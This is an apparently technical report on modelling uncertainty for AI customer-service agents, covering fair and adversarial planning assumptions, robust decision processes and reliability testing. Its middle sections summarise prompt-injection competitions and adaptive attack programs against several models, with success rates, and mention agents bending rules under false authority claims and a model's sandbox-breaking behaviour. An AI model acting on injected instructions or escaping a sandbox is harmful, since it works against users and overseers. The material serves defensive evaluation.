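Sometimes an action is fair only if nothing keeps undoing its effect. An agent that keeps walking towards a parcel will get there eventually, unless it also keeps walking away. Rodriguez and colleagues express this with assumptions of the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions with no members in common. If the agent takes an action from A infinitely often in a state, and takes actions from B only finitely often, then each outcome of the first action must follow infinitely often in that state. For each a in A, each state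 s and each s′ in T(s, a), the formula is

(□◇(s ∧ a) ∧ ¬□◇B) → □◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○s′),

where □◇B means that the agent takes actions from B infinitely often. If B is empty, this is ordinary fairness. An action that appears in no set A is adversarial. Dual FOND planning is therefore the special case in which every B is empty.

Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the definition with a model of four states and two actions, which also fits a variant of the refund. The agent asks the customer to choose between a card and a bank account, then submits the refund to the one the customer chose. A submission either pays the customer or sends the agent back to the question. The model allows only one policy, so whether it works depends entirely on the assumptions:

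| Asking | Submitting | Does the policy always reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | No |
| Fair | Adversarial | No |
| Adversarial | Fair | Yes |
| Fair | Fair | Yes |
| Fair | Fair if the agent stops asking | No |
| Fair if the agent stops submitting | Fair | Yes |

A customer who always chooses the card does no harm, because submissions to the card are fair too. The fifth row could describe a bank that restarts its checks whenever the agent asks for the payment details again. The agent asks after every failure, so it never stops asking, and the assumption gives no guarantee. If the agent could resubmit without asking, it could ask once, reuse the answer and reach the goal under the same assumption. So whether the payment tool counts as fair depends on the agent's policy.

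Rodriguez and colleagues' program checks a policy by working backwards from the goal, marking states from which the run must end at the goal. A state counts as fair if the policy's action there belongs to some A and every loop through the state that uses an action from the matching B also passes through a marked state. The program marks a fair state once at least one of its possible next states is marked, and any other state once all its possible next states are marked. The policy works if and only if the program marks every state the agent can enter.

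Their planner, FOND-ASP, does this in about 30 lines of answer set programming, a language for writing search problems as logical rules. They compared it with Strix, a general tool for temporal logic, on problems that mix conditional, fair and adversarial actions. On one solvable problem with 128 states, FOND-ASP took 1.55 seconds and Strix took 237 seconds. On another with 48 states, FOND-ASP took 0.11 seconds, while Strix did not finish within half an hour.

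FOND-ASP is limited by memory, which grows with the square of the number of states. It solved all the mixed problems with up to 512 states but ran out of its 8 GB of memory on those with 1,024. Two faster variants with simpler fairness tests solved the mixed problem with 1,024 states, but they can fail to find a policy when one exists. FOND-ASP solved only a tiny fraction of the standard planning benchmarks, which often have tens of thousands of states. It can handle a hand-made model of a refund procedure, but probably not a detailed model of a whole customer-service system.

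### Letting an opponent choose the probabilities

Fair and unfair labels cannot express partial knowledge of the odds. The shop may not know that its unprotected tool pays twice with probability 0.001, but its data may support a range of 0.0005 to 0.005. A robust Markov decision process models this partial knowledge by letting an opponent pick the probabilities from a permitted set.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents the theory for agents that maximise rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The same idea works for the risk of entering a fail state. Let U(s, a) be the set of permitted probability distributions over the next state. The least risk that the agent can guarantee, R(s), is 1 at every fail state, and elsewhere

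R(s) = min over available actions a of [ max over P in U(s, a) of ( sum over s′ of P(s′) × R(s′) ) ].

As before, R is the smallest solution. If each U(s, a) contains a single distribution, the equation is the risk equation for known probabilities. If each U(s, a) contains every distribution over T(s, a), the opponent puts all the probability on the worst outcome, and the equation becomes the one for the safe region.

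For Policy B, let d be the probability that one submission pays twice, and keep the probability that nothing happens at 0.099. The worst-case risk q satisfies

q = max over d between 0.0005 and 0.005 of (d + 0.099q).

The opponent always picks d = 0.005, so q = 0.005/0.901, or about 0.00555.

| Chance that one submission pays twice | Risk per refund | Expected double payments in 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
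| 0.0005 | 0.055% | 5.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.111% | 11 |
| 0.005 | 0.555% | 55 |

With the whole range permitted, Policy B still meets a limit of 1%. It no longer meets the limit of one in 500, which it met when the shop trusted the single figure of 0.001.

The probability that nothing happens can matter even more. If an opponent could raise it to 0.99 while keeping d at 0.005, the total risk would be 0.005/0.01 = 50%, because the agent tries again whenever nothing happens and faces the risk d each time. A limit of three attempts would keep the total risk below 1.5%, whatever value the opponent chose for that probability.

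Designers usually build the permitted set around an estimate, for example by including every distribution within a certain distance of it. One of Grand-Clément's exercises shows that if the true probabilities stay constant and the method for building the set captures them 95% of the time, the worst-case figure for the resulting policy is valid at least 95% of the time.

The equation also assumes that the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently, a condition called rectangularity. Without it, even computing a given policy's worst-case performance can be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) notes that rectangular models make the computation manageable but are known to be conservative.

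In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other always leads to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy with memory can try one action and then choose correctly for the rest of the run, while a policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time. A model that treats the two actions independently lets the opponent make both bad, so nothing the agent does in that model will help.

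### Chance and an opponent in the same model

In the extended refund example, the customer is an opponent, and the payment tool's outcomes can have known probabilities. Stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, can represent both. In each state, two players with opposite interests each choose an action, and their actions together determine the probability of each next state.

Such a game gives probabilities for a policy's outcomes, whereas dual planning can only accept or reject the policy. If the agent waits indefinitely for confirmation, the customer can reduce the probability of a correct refund to zero. If the agent uses three reminders instead, the customer can delay the submissions but not change their outcomes. Both policies therefore keep their earlier probabilities of paying correctly, and Policy B's risk of a double payment does not rise.

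If both players choose at the same time, the agent may do best by choosing at random. For instance, a shop that checks only some refunds for fraud should not let customers predict which ones.

A robust Markov decision process can be written as a stochastic game. After the agent takes action a in state s, the opponent picks a distribution from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Grand-Clément traces this observation to the first paper on robust decision processes, by Satia and Lave in 1973. Players in a game can change their behaviour during a run, whereas the opponent in the standard robust model fixes the probabilities at the start. Under rectangularity and the usual technical conditions, this difference does not matter for discounted rewards, and each side has a best strategy that does not depend on the history.

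### Sets of distributions in agent foundations

The models so far all start from a list of states and outcomes. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, comes from agent foundations, the study of how idealised agents should reason and choose. It is for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, calls this the nonrealizable setting, in which the true distribution need not be among those the agent considers. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Kosoy, presents this as a problem that plagues ordinary Bayesian agents, which spread their belief over complete hypotheses.

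The theory builds on credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.) Given a credal set κ, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

min over ζ in κ of E_ζ[reward of a],

where E_ζ is the expected value under the distribution ζ. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates credal sets with two urns. Drawing a red ball has a probability of 50% with the first urn and an unknown probability with the second. By symmetry, a Bayesian agent assigns 50% to red in the second urn too, so it values a bet on either urn equally. People tend to prefer the urn they know. If the credal set allows every mixture in the second urn, a bet that pays 100 for red is worth 50 with the first urn but 0 with the second, which matches their preference.

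The refund agent's credal set could fix the payment tool's success rate at 0.9 and allow every possible behaviour by the customer. The agent would then rely on probabilities for the tool and plan for the worst from the customer. Infradistributions, the theory's basic objects, generalise credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to learning agents and, as its title indicates, reports an advantage in the worst case. But as with robust decision processes, if the true odds lie outside the set, the agent may do worse than its calculated minimum.

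### When a label is wrong

One wrong label can void the guarantee, and more labels give the designer more chances to make a mistake. If a model has ten labels and each is independently right with probability 0.95, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. More detailed assumptions also make planners harder to write. Rodriguez and colleagues report that their 2021 planner had a subtle bug in its rule for deciding which states are fair, and that they corrected it in the 2022 version.

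Using one assumption for everything doesn't remove this problem, though. The assumption that all outcomes are fair is false if any one of the ten sources is hostile. With separate labels, the designer can at least correct the label for that source.

A mistaken assumption is also dangerous only when it is too mild. Changing a label from fair to adversarial adds runs on which the policy has to succeed and removes none, so a policy that works with the adversarial label also works with the fair one. The same is true of adding actions to the set B in a conditional assumption, or of enlarging the set of permitted probabilities. Designers who are unsure can choose the more hostile option, solve the task both ways, and compare the results to see what they lose by being cautious.

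The effect of treating the payment tool as an opponent depends heavily on whether the shop has a clerk. With a clerk, the shop can use the earlier policy of three submissions followed by a handover. At the failure rate assumed there, about ten of 10,000 refunds a year would go to the clerk, and avoiding those ten is a poor reason to rely on the tool being fair. Without a clerk, the same assumption leaves the shop with no policy at all, so it has to either find evidence that the tool is fair or pay for a fallback.

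Adversarial labels don't help if the designer has missed an outcome or has treated one source of uncertainty as two. In the extended refund example, a customer who gives the details of a closed bank account controls the result of submitting as well as the confirmation, because every submission to that account will fail. Submitting then needs the adversarial label too, and the agent needs a limit on submissions as well as on reminders.

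## What the evidence shows about tools, users and other agents

Whether a source of uncertainty should be treated as adversarial, random or fair depends on how it behaves, which experiments can partly reveal. Researchers have measured how well language-model agents cope with failing tools, how much the agents depend on a user's wording and how often hostile content misleads them. Researchers know less about how agents affect one another.

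### Do tool failures pass on a retry?

Policy A, which resubmits a refund with duplicate protection, works only if the payment tool recovers after a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cope with failing tools. The tests used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the simulated customer service described earlier, because an audit had found errors in the other 24. They also used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning.

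One study ran agents on τ-bench and GAIA tasks with and without injected faults, then divided the success rate with faults by the rate without. For most models, this ratio was close to 1 on τ-bench and nearly as high on GAIA, so the faults barely lowered their success rates.

But the faults were mild. According to the published pseudocode, each tool call has a fault with probability 0.2. The program around the tool then makes up to three attempts to recover, which work with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a failure only if all three attempts fail, which happens with probability

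0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021.

The agent sees about 2% of calls fail, and a task with ten calls has only a 19% chance of including at least one visible failure. The program draws a new random number for each call, so a retry works with probability 0.979 whatever happened before. Because the experiment assumes that failures are random and independent, it shows that agents can handle such failures, but not whether real tools fail this way.

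Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of the injected faults, and the rest are incomplete, malformed or empty replies. All these faults clear equally easily, including the rate limits, although a real service may block a client for longer if it keeps trying. None is a persistent failure, such as a revoked permission or a closed bank account. In their research agenda, Rabanser and colleagues ask for a classification that separates transient errors, which a retry fixes, from persistent ones.

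The simulation also makes retries safer than they are in practice. When the program reports a timeout, it has never passed the call to the tool, so resending the call can't duplicate an action. Li's sandbox injected a harder kind of timeout, in which the request may still be on its way, and frontier models then duplicated an action in more than half of the episodes. An agent that duplicates actions this way can still score well on both benchmarks in the reliability study, because the fault score is higher for agents that carry on, whether or not that was safe.

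A shop can also use its own logs to check whether failures are independent, by comparing first attempts with later ones. If they are independent, an attempt that follows three failures succeeds as often as a first attempt. In the earlier example, 1% of customers had closed their accounts and submissions to the others failed with probability 0.1. First attempts succeed 89% of the time, but a fourth attempt after three failures succeeds only about 8% of the time. The shop could infer from a drop that large that some failures persist, even if it didn't know why.

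### Would the agent succeed if it started again?

The agent itself is another source of uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions and calculated (2p − 1)² for each, where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 for a four-to-one split, and 0.04 for a three-to-two split. The average was low for every model, including the newest ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it, so for those models the variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

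An inconsistent agent is hard to rely on, but it can recover from many of its failures by starting again. If an agent completes a task with probability 0.8 on each independent run, it succeeds in all five runs only 33% of the time, but in at least one 99.97% of the time. If all five runs fail, the task probably needs a different method or a person.

Running an agent again doesn't help when the goal is to avoid a bad outcome, because a second run can't undo a wrong payment made in the first. In the τ-bench tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation for all models. Recent frontier models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. A language model, GPT-4o, judged which actions were violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can be unreliable too.

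### Ordinary users

Customers vary a great deal, but most aren't trying to make the agent fail. To imitate this variety, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information. Most frontier models did almost as well on the reworded τ-bench tasks as on the originals, but several models did markedly worse on GAIA. Models handled technical failures better than rephrased requests, which the researchers found counterintuitive.

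They suggest that the benchmarks differ because of how many ways an agent can go wrong. A reworded request to an airline still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, whereas an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may search for something else. Handling refunds with a handful of tools resembles the airline tasks. But real customers may vary more than either benchmark suggests, because a language model played the customers in τ-bench and another wrote the rewordings.

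Ordinary users can be treated as random as long as the designer is clear about what is random. Writing style varies between customers but changes little within a conversation. Suppose the agent misunderstands 2% of customers, or about 200 in 10,000. If each further try were an independent draw, asking those 200 again would leave only about four misunderstood. But if the cause is how a customer writes, most of the 200 will be misunderstood again, and the agent needs a different approach for them, such as a form with fixed choices.

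Some customers also have a reason to mislead the agent, even if they aren't technically attackers. One of the τ-bench checks in the reliability study is whether agents bend the rules in response to emotional appeals, false claims of authority or threats to complain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A shop can therefore treat a customer's spelling as random and their claim that a manager approved the refund as adversarial, even in the same message.

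### Hostile content

Someone other than the user may hide instructions in the emails, web pages or files an agent reads, to make it act against the user's wishes. These instructions are called a prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

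The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3.2% of the total. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If no attack may ever succeed, all 13 models fail, since an opponent needs only one attack that works. A lower rate still makes an attacker do more work. If attempts were independent, the first success would take 200 attempts on average at a rate of 0.5% and about 12 at 8.5%. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

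Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not a measure of how often real attacks happen. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would first have to find out. But the agents answered for only one turn, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over a longer exchange. A few skilled participants also influenced the results disproportionately.

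Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also builds a fixed benchmark from attacks that worked in its contests. The version in the system card covers 37 scenarios and contains 1,804 attacks, which the company selected because they worked against many models. The results exclude models that had been targets in the competitions, because many of the attacks were tailored to those models. A fixed benchmark like this measures how a model handles known attacks.

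An adaptive attacker, who changes the next attempt in the light of how the agent responded to earlier ones, is a harder test. Gray Swan has a program for this called Shade. The company trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it without further training against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later built a stronger version with longer training on more varied attacks. The table compares two models, both with extended thinking and without the extra software that screens tool results for injections:

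| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool: success in one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fixed pool: success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Shade: successful attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Shade: scenarios with at least one success | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade: successful attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger Shade: scenarios with at least one success | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

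Fable 5.1 looks better than Opus 5 on the fixed pool, worse against the first version of Shade, and better against the second. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could confidently choose either model, depending on the test. The pool also covers tool use and computer use, while these Shade results cover only coding. That difference doesn't explain the gap between Fable 5.1's own pool and Shade results, because in the pool's coding scenarios attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts only 0.3% of the time.

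Most of the reversal comes from a safeguard for a different problem, a classifier that detects dangerous cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1 and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, compared with 57% of those meant for Opus 5. The attack succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that the older model answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against the stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and the attack succeeded in none of them.

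These zeros don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because it answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and those may have contained the weaker attacks. In a separate test of browser use, 8 of the 29 successful attacks involved no older model. On the fixed pool, the older model did about as well as Fable 5.1, with attacks succeeding in 0.06% of the requests it answered and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered. It did worse in the Shade tests and in the browser test, where it was used in 11% of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. The attackers in both of those had practised on earlier Claude models.

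Anthropic describes the Shade tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of the target and risk detection each time they try. The figures therefore show how far a determined attacker could get under favourable conditions, and a shop can't multiply them by its number of customers to predict its losses.

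These figures can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the new model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If the classifiers now pass fewer requests to an older model, the same attacker would face a different mix of models, and the 9.26% would no longer apply.

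### What an average success rate hides

It is tempting to use 9.26% as the probability that any attempt succeeds. If that were right, and attempts were independent, a scenario would survive all 200 attempts with probability

(1 − 0.0926)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000036.

The chance that even one of the 40 scenarios survived would be about one in seven million. In fact, nine survived. The same calculation fails for other models and settings:

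| Test with 200 attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected to fall | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 40.0 of 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, tool results screened | 2.05% | 39.4 of 40 | 18 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 39.8 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, coding, tool results screened | 0.39% | 21.7 of 40 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.30% | 18.1 of 40 | 7 |
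| Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 13.9 of 14 | 6 |

The successes are concentrated in some of the scenarios. For Fable 5.1, 9.26% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 741. All of these were in 31 of the 40 scenarios, which averaged about 24 successes each, a rate of 12%. The rate may also vary widely among those 31.

One possible explanation is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Another is that attempts within a scenario are so similar that when one fails, the rest tend to fail too. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right, and both may be. Either way, 200 attempts at one scenario give much less information than 200 independent trials.

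VentureBeat reported a similar pattern from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026. When an agent that operates a graphical interface had no safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

The fixed pool is less informative on this question because its success rates are so low. When successes are this rare, the chance of at least one grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts even if the successes are somewhat concentrated, so only a long series of attempts can show whether they are. For example, Fable 5.1's success rate before rounding is 0.07% per attempt. Independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 1.0% of the time within 15, which matches the reported figure, but somewhat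 concentrated successes would give nearly the same result.

Because successful attacks are concentrated in certain scenarios, the average rate does not describe any particular deployment. At the average of 9.26% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have a 62% chance of breaking a shop's agent at least once. The risk is much lower for a shop whose set-up resembles one of the nine surviving scenarios, and higher for one that resembles the weakest scenarios, which an attacker with a choice will target. Anyone planning with probabilities should therefore use the rate in the weakest scenario, or a range that includes it, and expect even that rate to rise when the attacker improves. The stronger Shade raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% without any change to the model.

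### Other agents that respond to the policy

A payment tool fails about as often under one refund policy as under another, but another agent may change its behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose a shop requires proof that a parcel never arrived, and 1% of the claims in its logs are false. If the shop then lets its agent pay small refunds without proof, the 1% figure no longer applies, because customers and their shopping agents can learn that false claims now succeed.

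We write σ(π) for how the others behave when the shop follows policy π. The logs record how the old policy π₀ did against σ(π₀), but the shop needs to know how the new policy π₁ will do against σ(π₁), and more logs from π₀ won't show that. If the shop corrects its policy after seeing new logs, the others can adjust again, and the results may never settle. We can avoid this problem with the stochastic games from the previous section, by looking for a policy that works against every strategy the others could adopt. This is often too pessimistic, because most shopping agents are trying to get a refund for their customer, not to harm the shop for its own sake.

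The competition gives some evidence of this kind of adjustment, though only by people. Participants saw how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they could reuse on one model what had worked on another. There is less evidence about agents that interact with other agents. Rabanser and colleagues leave such systems to future work, and Anthropic says its automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour has relatively thin coverage of scenarios with several agents.

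Agents can also block each other without any conflict of interest. Suppose two copies of an agent try to update the same customer record, and the database rejects both requests if they arrive together. If both copies wait exactly five seconds before trying again, they collide again, and this can go on forever. Each copy's policy could be strong-cyclic in a model that assumes the database is fair, but that assumption is false here because the two requests always arrive together. The designer can make it true by having each copy choose a short or a long wait at random. The copies then collide again with probability 1/2, and the chance of ten further collisions in a row is less than one in a thousand.

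### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model also tend to share its weaknesses. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. As with the faulty update described earlier, copies that react identically will rarely fall for the email, but when one does, they all will, so the risk limit has to cover the whole fleet.

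The Shade results contain an indirect example. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are different models, but Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the coding requests meant for Fable 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1. The attacker succeeded in 9.70% of attempts against Fable 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios for each. A company that used one as a backup for the other would in practice have relied on Opus 4.8 for nearly all coding requests to either.

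Different models can also share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. They note that this may overstate the similarity, because participants deliberately reused what had worked elsewhere. They also published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed-source model. Using models from different developers should therefore reduce shared failures but not eliminate them.

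This matters for any design in which agents check each other's work. If three agents each make a mistake with probability 0.1 and the majority decides, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases when the mistakes are independent and in 10% when all three make the same mistakes, which is no better than a single agent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that the classical results on such votes assume independent errors, whereas language-model agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways. Their consistency results suggest that copies of one model don't behave identically either, so the error rate for three copies probably lies between 2.8% and 10%.

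The same caution applies to layers of protection. Besides the model's own resistance, Anthropic uses probes, the software mentioned above that screens tool results for injections before the model acts on them. If the probes missed a fixed share of attacks, regardless of whether the model would have resisted them, they would cut the success rate by the same factor for every model. Against the stronger Shade, they did nothing of the kind:

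| Model, with thinking | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks without the probes, and the probes stopped few of the rest. One likely reason is that the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 also tended to get past the probes. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates as if they were independent would therefore greatly underestimate the combined failure rate for Sonnet 5. Using the probes' miss rate from Opus 5, the estimate would be 0.20 × 19.47% = 3.9%, about a quarter of the measured 15.76%.

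Layers that act at different points can do better. In the browser test, Anthropic combined the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, compared with 29 successes when both were off. However, the attacks came from earlier trials against Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not tailored to the two classifiers.

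### Which assumption each source supports

The table gives the mildest assumption that the evidence supports for each source.

| Source | Assumption | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short tool outages | Random, with retries that usually work | Weak: agents cope with such faults, but the main experiment built in the independence |
| Timeouts that may hide a completed action | Adversarial for avoidance, unless the service accepts idempotency keys | Strong: Li's proof and an experiment with nine models agree |
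| Lasting tool failures, such as a closed account | Adversarial for goal-reaching, with a limit on retries | Strong in theory, but how common they are depends on the tool |
| The agent's own variation between runs | Random, at a different rate for each task | Moderate: 15 models and five runs per task, but only two benchmarks |
| Ordinary users' wording | Random between users, mostly fixed for each user | Moderate for the effect of rewording, weak for the rest, because language models played the users |
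| Users' claims when money is at stake | Adversarial | Weak: mostly an argument from incentives |
| Hostile content | Adversarial | Strong: all 13 models in the competition failed, and success rates changed with the attacker |
| Other parties' agents | Adversarial, or limited to strategies that serve their known goals | Weak: theory, and people who adapted in the competition |
| Copies of the same model | Random, but with shared failures | Weak to moderate: indirect evidence from shared fallback models and attacks that transfer |

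## How the choice changes testing

A shop that treats payment failures as random needs to know how often they happen. If it treats customers as opponents, it needs to know whether any conversation can end in a double payment, and an average is little help in finding out. If it relies on retries, it needs to know whether the agent can end up in a state from which no retry will help. Each question needs its own test, because an agent can do well on one and fail another.

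### Counting failures in realistic runs

To check a risk limit, a tester draws cases at random from realistic use, runs the agent on each and counts the harmful runs. Suppose the agent causes harm with probability p per run and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know which values of p would make a clean result less than 5% likely:

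(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, which means n × ln(1 − p) < ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the condition holds when p is above about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

Supporting a limit of 1% requires 299 clean runs, and supporting a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The shop that wanted at most a 1% chance of any double payment in 10,000 refunds needed a limit of about one in a million per refund. To support that limit by sampling alone, it would have to test about three million refunds without a double payment.

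The test also rejects many good agents. Policy B, which resubmits without duplicate protection, pays twice in one refund out of 901. That is well within a limit of 1%, but the policy completes 299 refunds without a double payment only 72% of the time. If the tester allows one failure, the test needs 473 runs, and Policy B passes 90% of the time. The tester has to choose the rule before starting, because extending a failed test until the agent passes raises the chance of approving a bad agent above 5%.

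Running the same cases repeatedly is a poor substitute for drawing new ones. Suppose the agent always pays twice when a customer has an unusual type of account, and 0.5% of customers have one. If the failure limit is 0.1%, the agent fails five times as often as allowed. A test of 300 customers with ten runs each has a 22% chance of including no such customer, so that all 3,000 runs could pass. With 3,000 different customers, the chance of including none is less than one in a million.

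### Succeeding every time or at least once

Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is on a given task. Researchers summarise the results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

A tester can estimate both from a larger number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

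pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The tester then averages over tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.47. Pass@3 is 1, because with only two failures every group of three includes a success.

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures:

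| Agent | Average success | Pass^10 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 11% | almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first agent suits work that someone can check and restart, such as drafting a report. The second is better if nobody checks the results, as long as the shop knows which tasks that agent can't do.

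Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so it solved about 42% in some runs but not others.

The study also gives results for three runs per task. The last column below shows what pass^3 would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

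| Model | Average success | Pass^3 | Average success cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three models were much more consistent than would be expected from their average success rates alone, because some tasks were easy for them and others nearly impossible. So a shop can't work out from its agent's average success rate how often the agent will handle the same kind of refund correctly three times in a row.

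Turning off the randomness in the model's output did not solve the problem. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with three smaller models, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. When they made cosmetic changes to the desktop that had no bearing on the tasks, Claude's pass^3 dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%. A tester who runs every case on an identical desktop would miss this drop and overestimate the agent's reliability in use.

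Both measures count success at the task, so neither measures safety. An agent that politely gives up counts as a failure, just like one that pays twice. To use pass^k for avoidance, the shop has to redefine success as "no double payment". Pass@k is useless for avoidance because a run without a double payment does not make up for a double payment in another run.

### Searching for a bad run

If an opponent chooses the outcomes, a policy fails the test even if it would fail only once in a million random runs. Random sampling is a slow way to find such rare failures. Suppose a double payment requires three tool errors in a row, each with a probability of 1%. A tester would need about three million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A tester who controls the simulated tool can make it fail three times in a row instead.

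Fuzzing automates this by generating many test runs and steering them towards failures. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examined MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for learned policies. MDPFuzz keeps and varies the inputs that exposed a weakness or led to new behaviour. Looking for new behaviour is meant to make faults more likely to turn up.

A harmful run does not prove that the policy made a mistake, because harm may have been unavoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues built a testing method around that point in *Debugging a Policy*, where a situation counts as a bug only if some other policy would do better. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, a project led from Saarland University, extended the method to actions with several outcomes. They use two definitions:

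- A bug is a state from which the tested policy can reach a fail state, although another policy could avoid all fail states for certain.
- A fault, as defined earlier, is a decision that can take the agent out of the safe region.

If a car accelerates towards a wall, that decision is a fault. The state 27 steps earlier, when the car turned a corner, is a bug because the policy crashes from there when it could have avoided crashing. The turn may still have been sensible. If another object hits the car and no driver could have prevented it, there is no bug.

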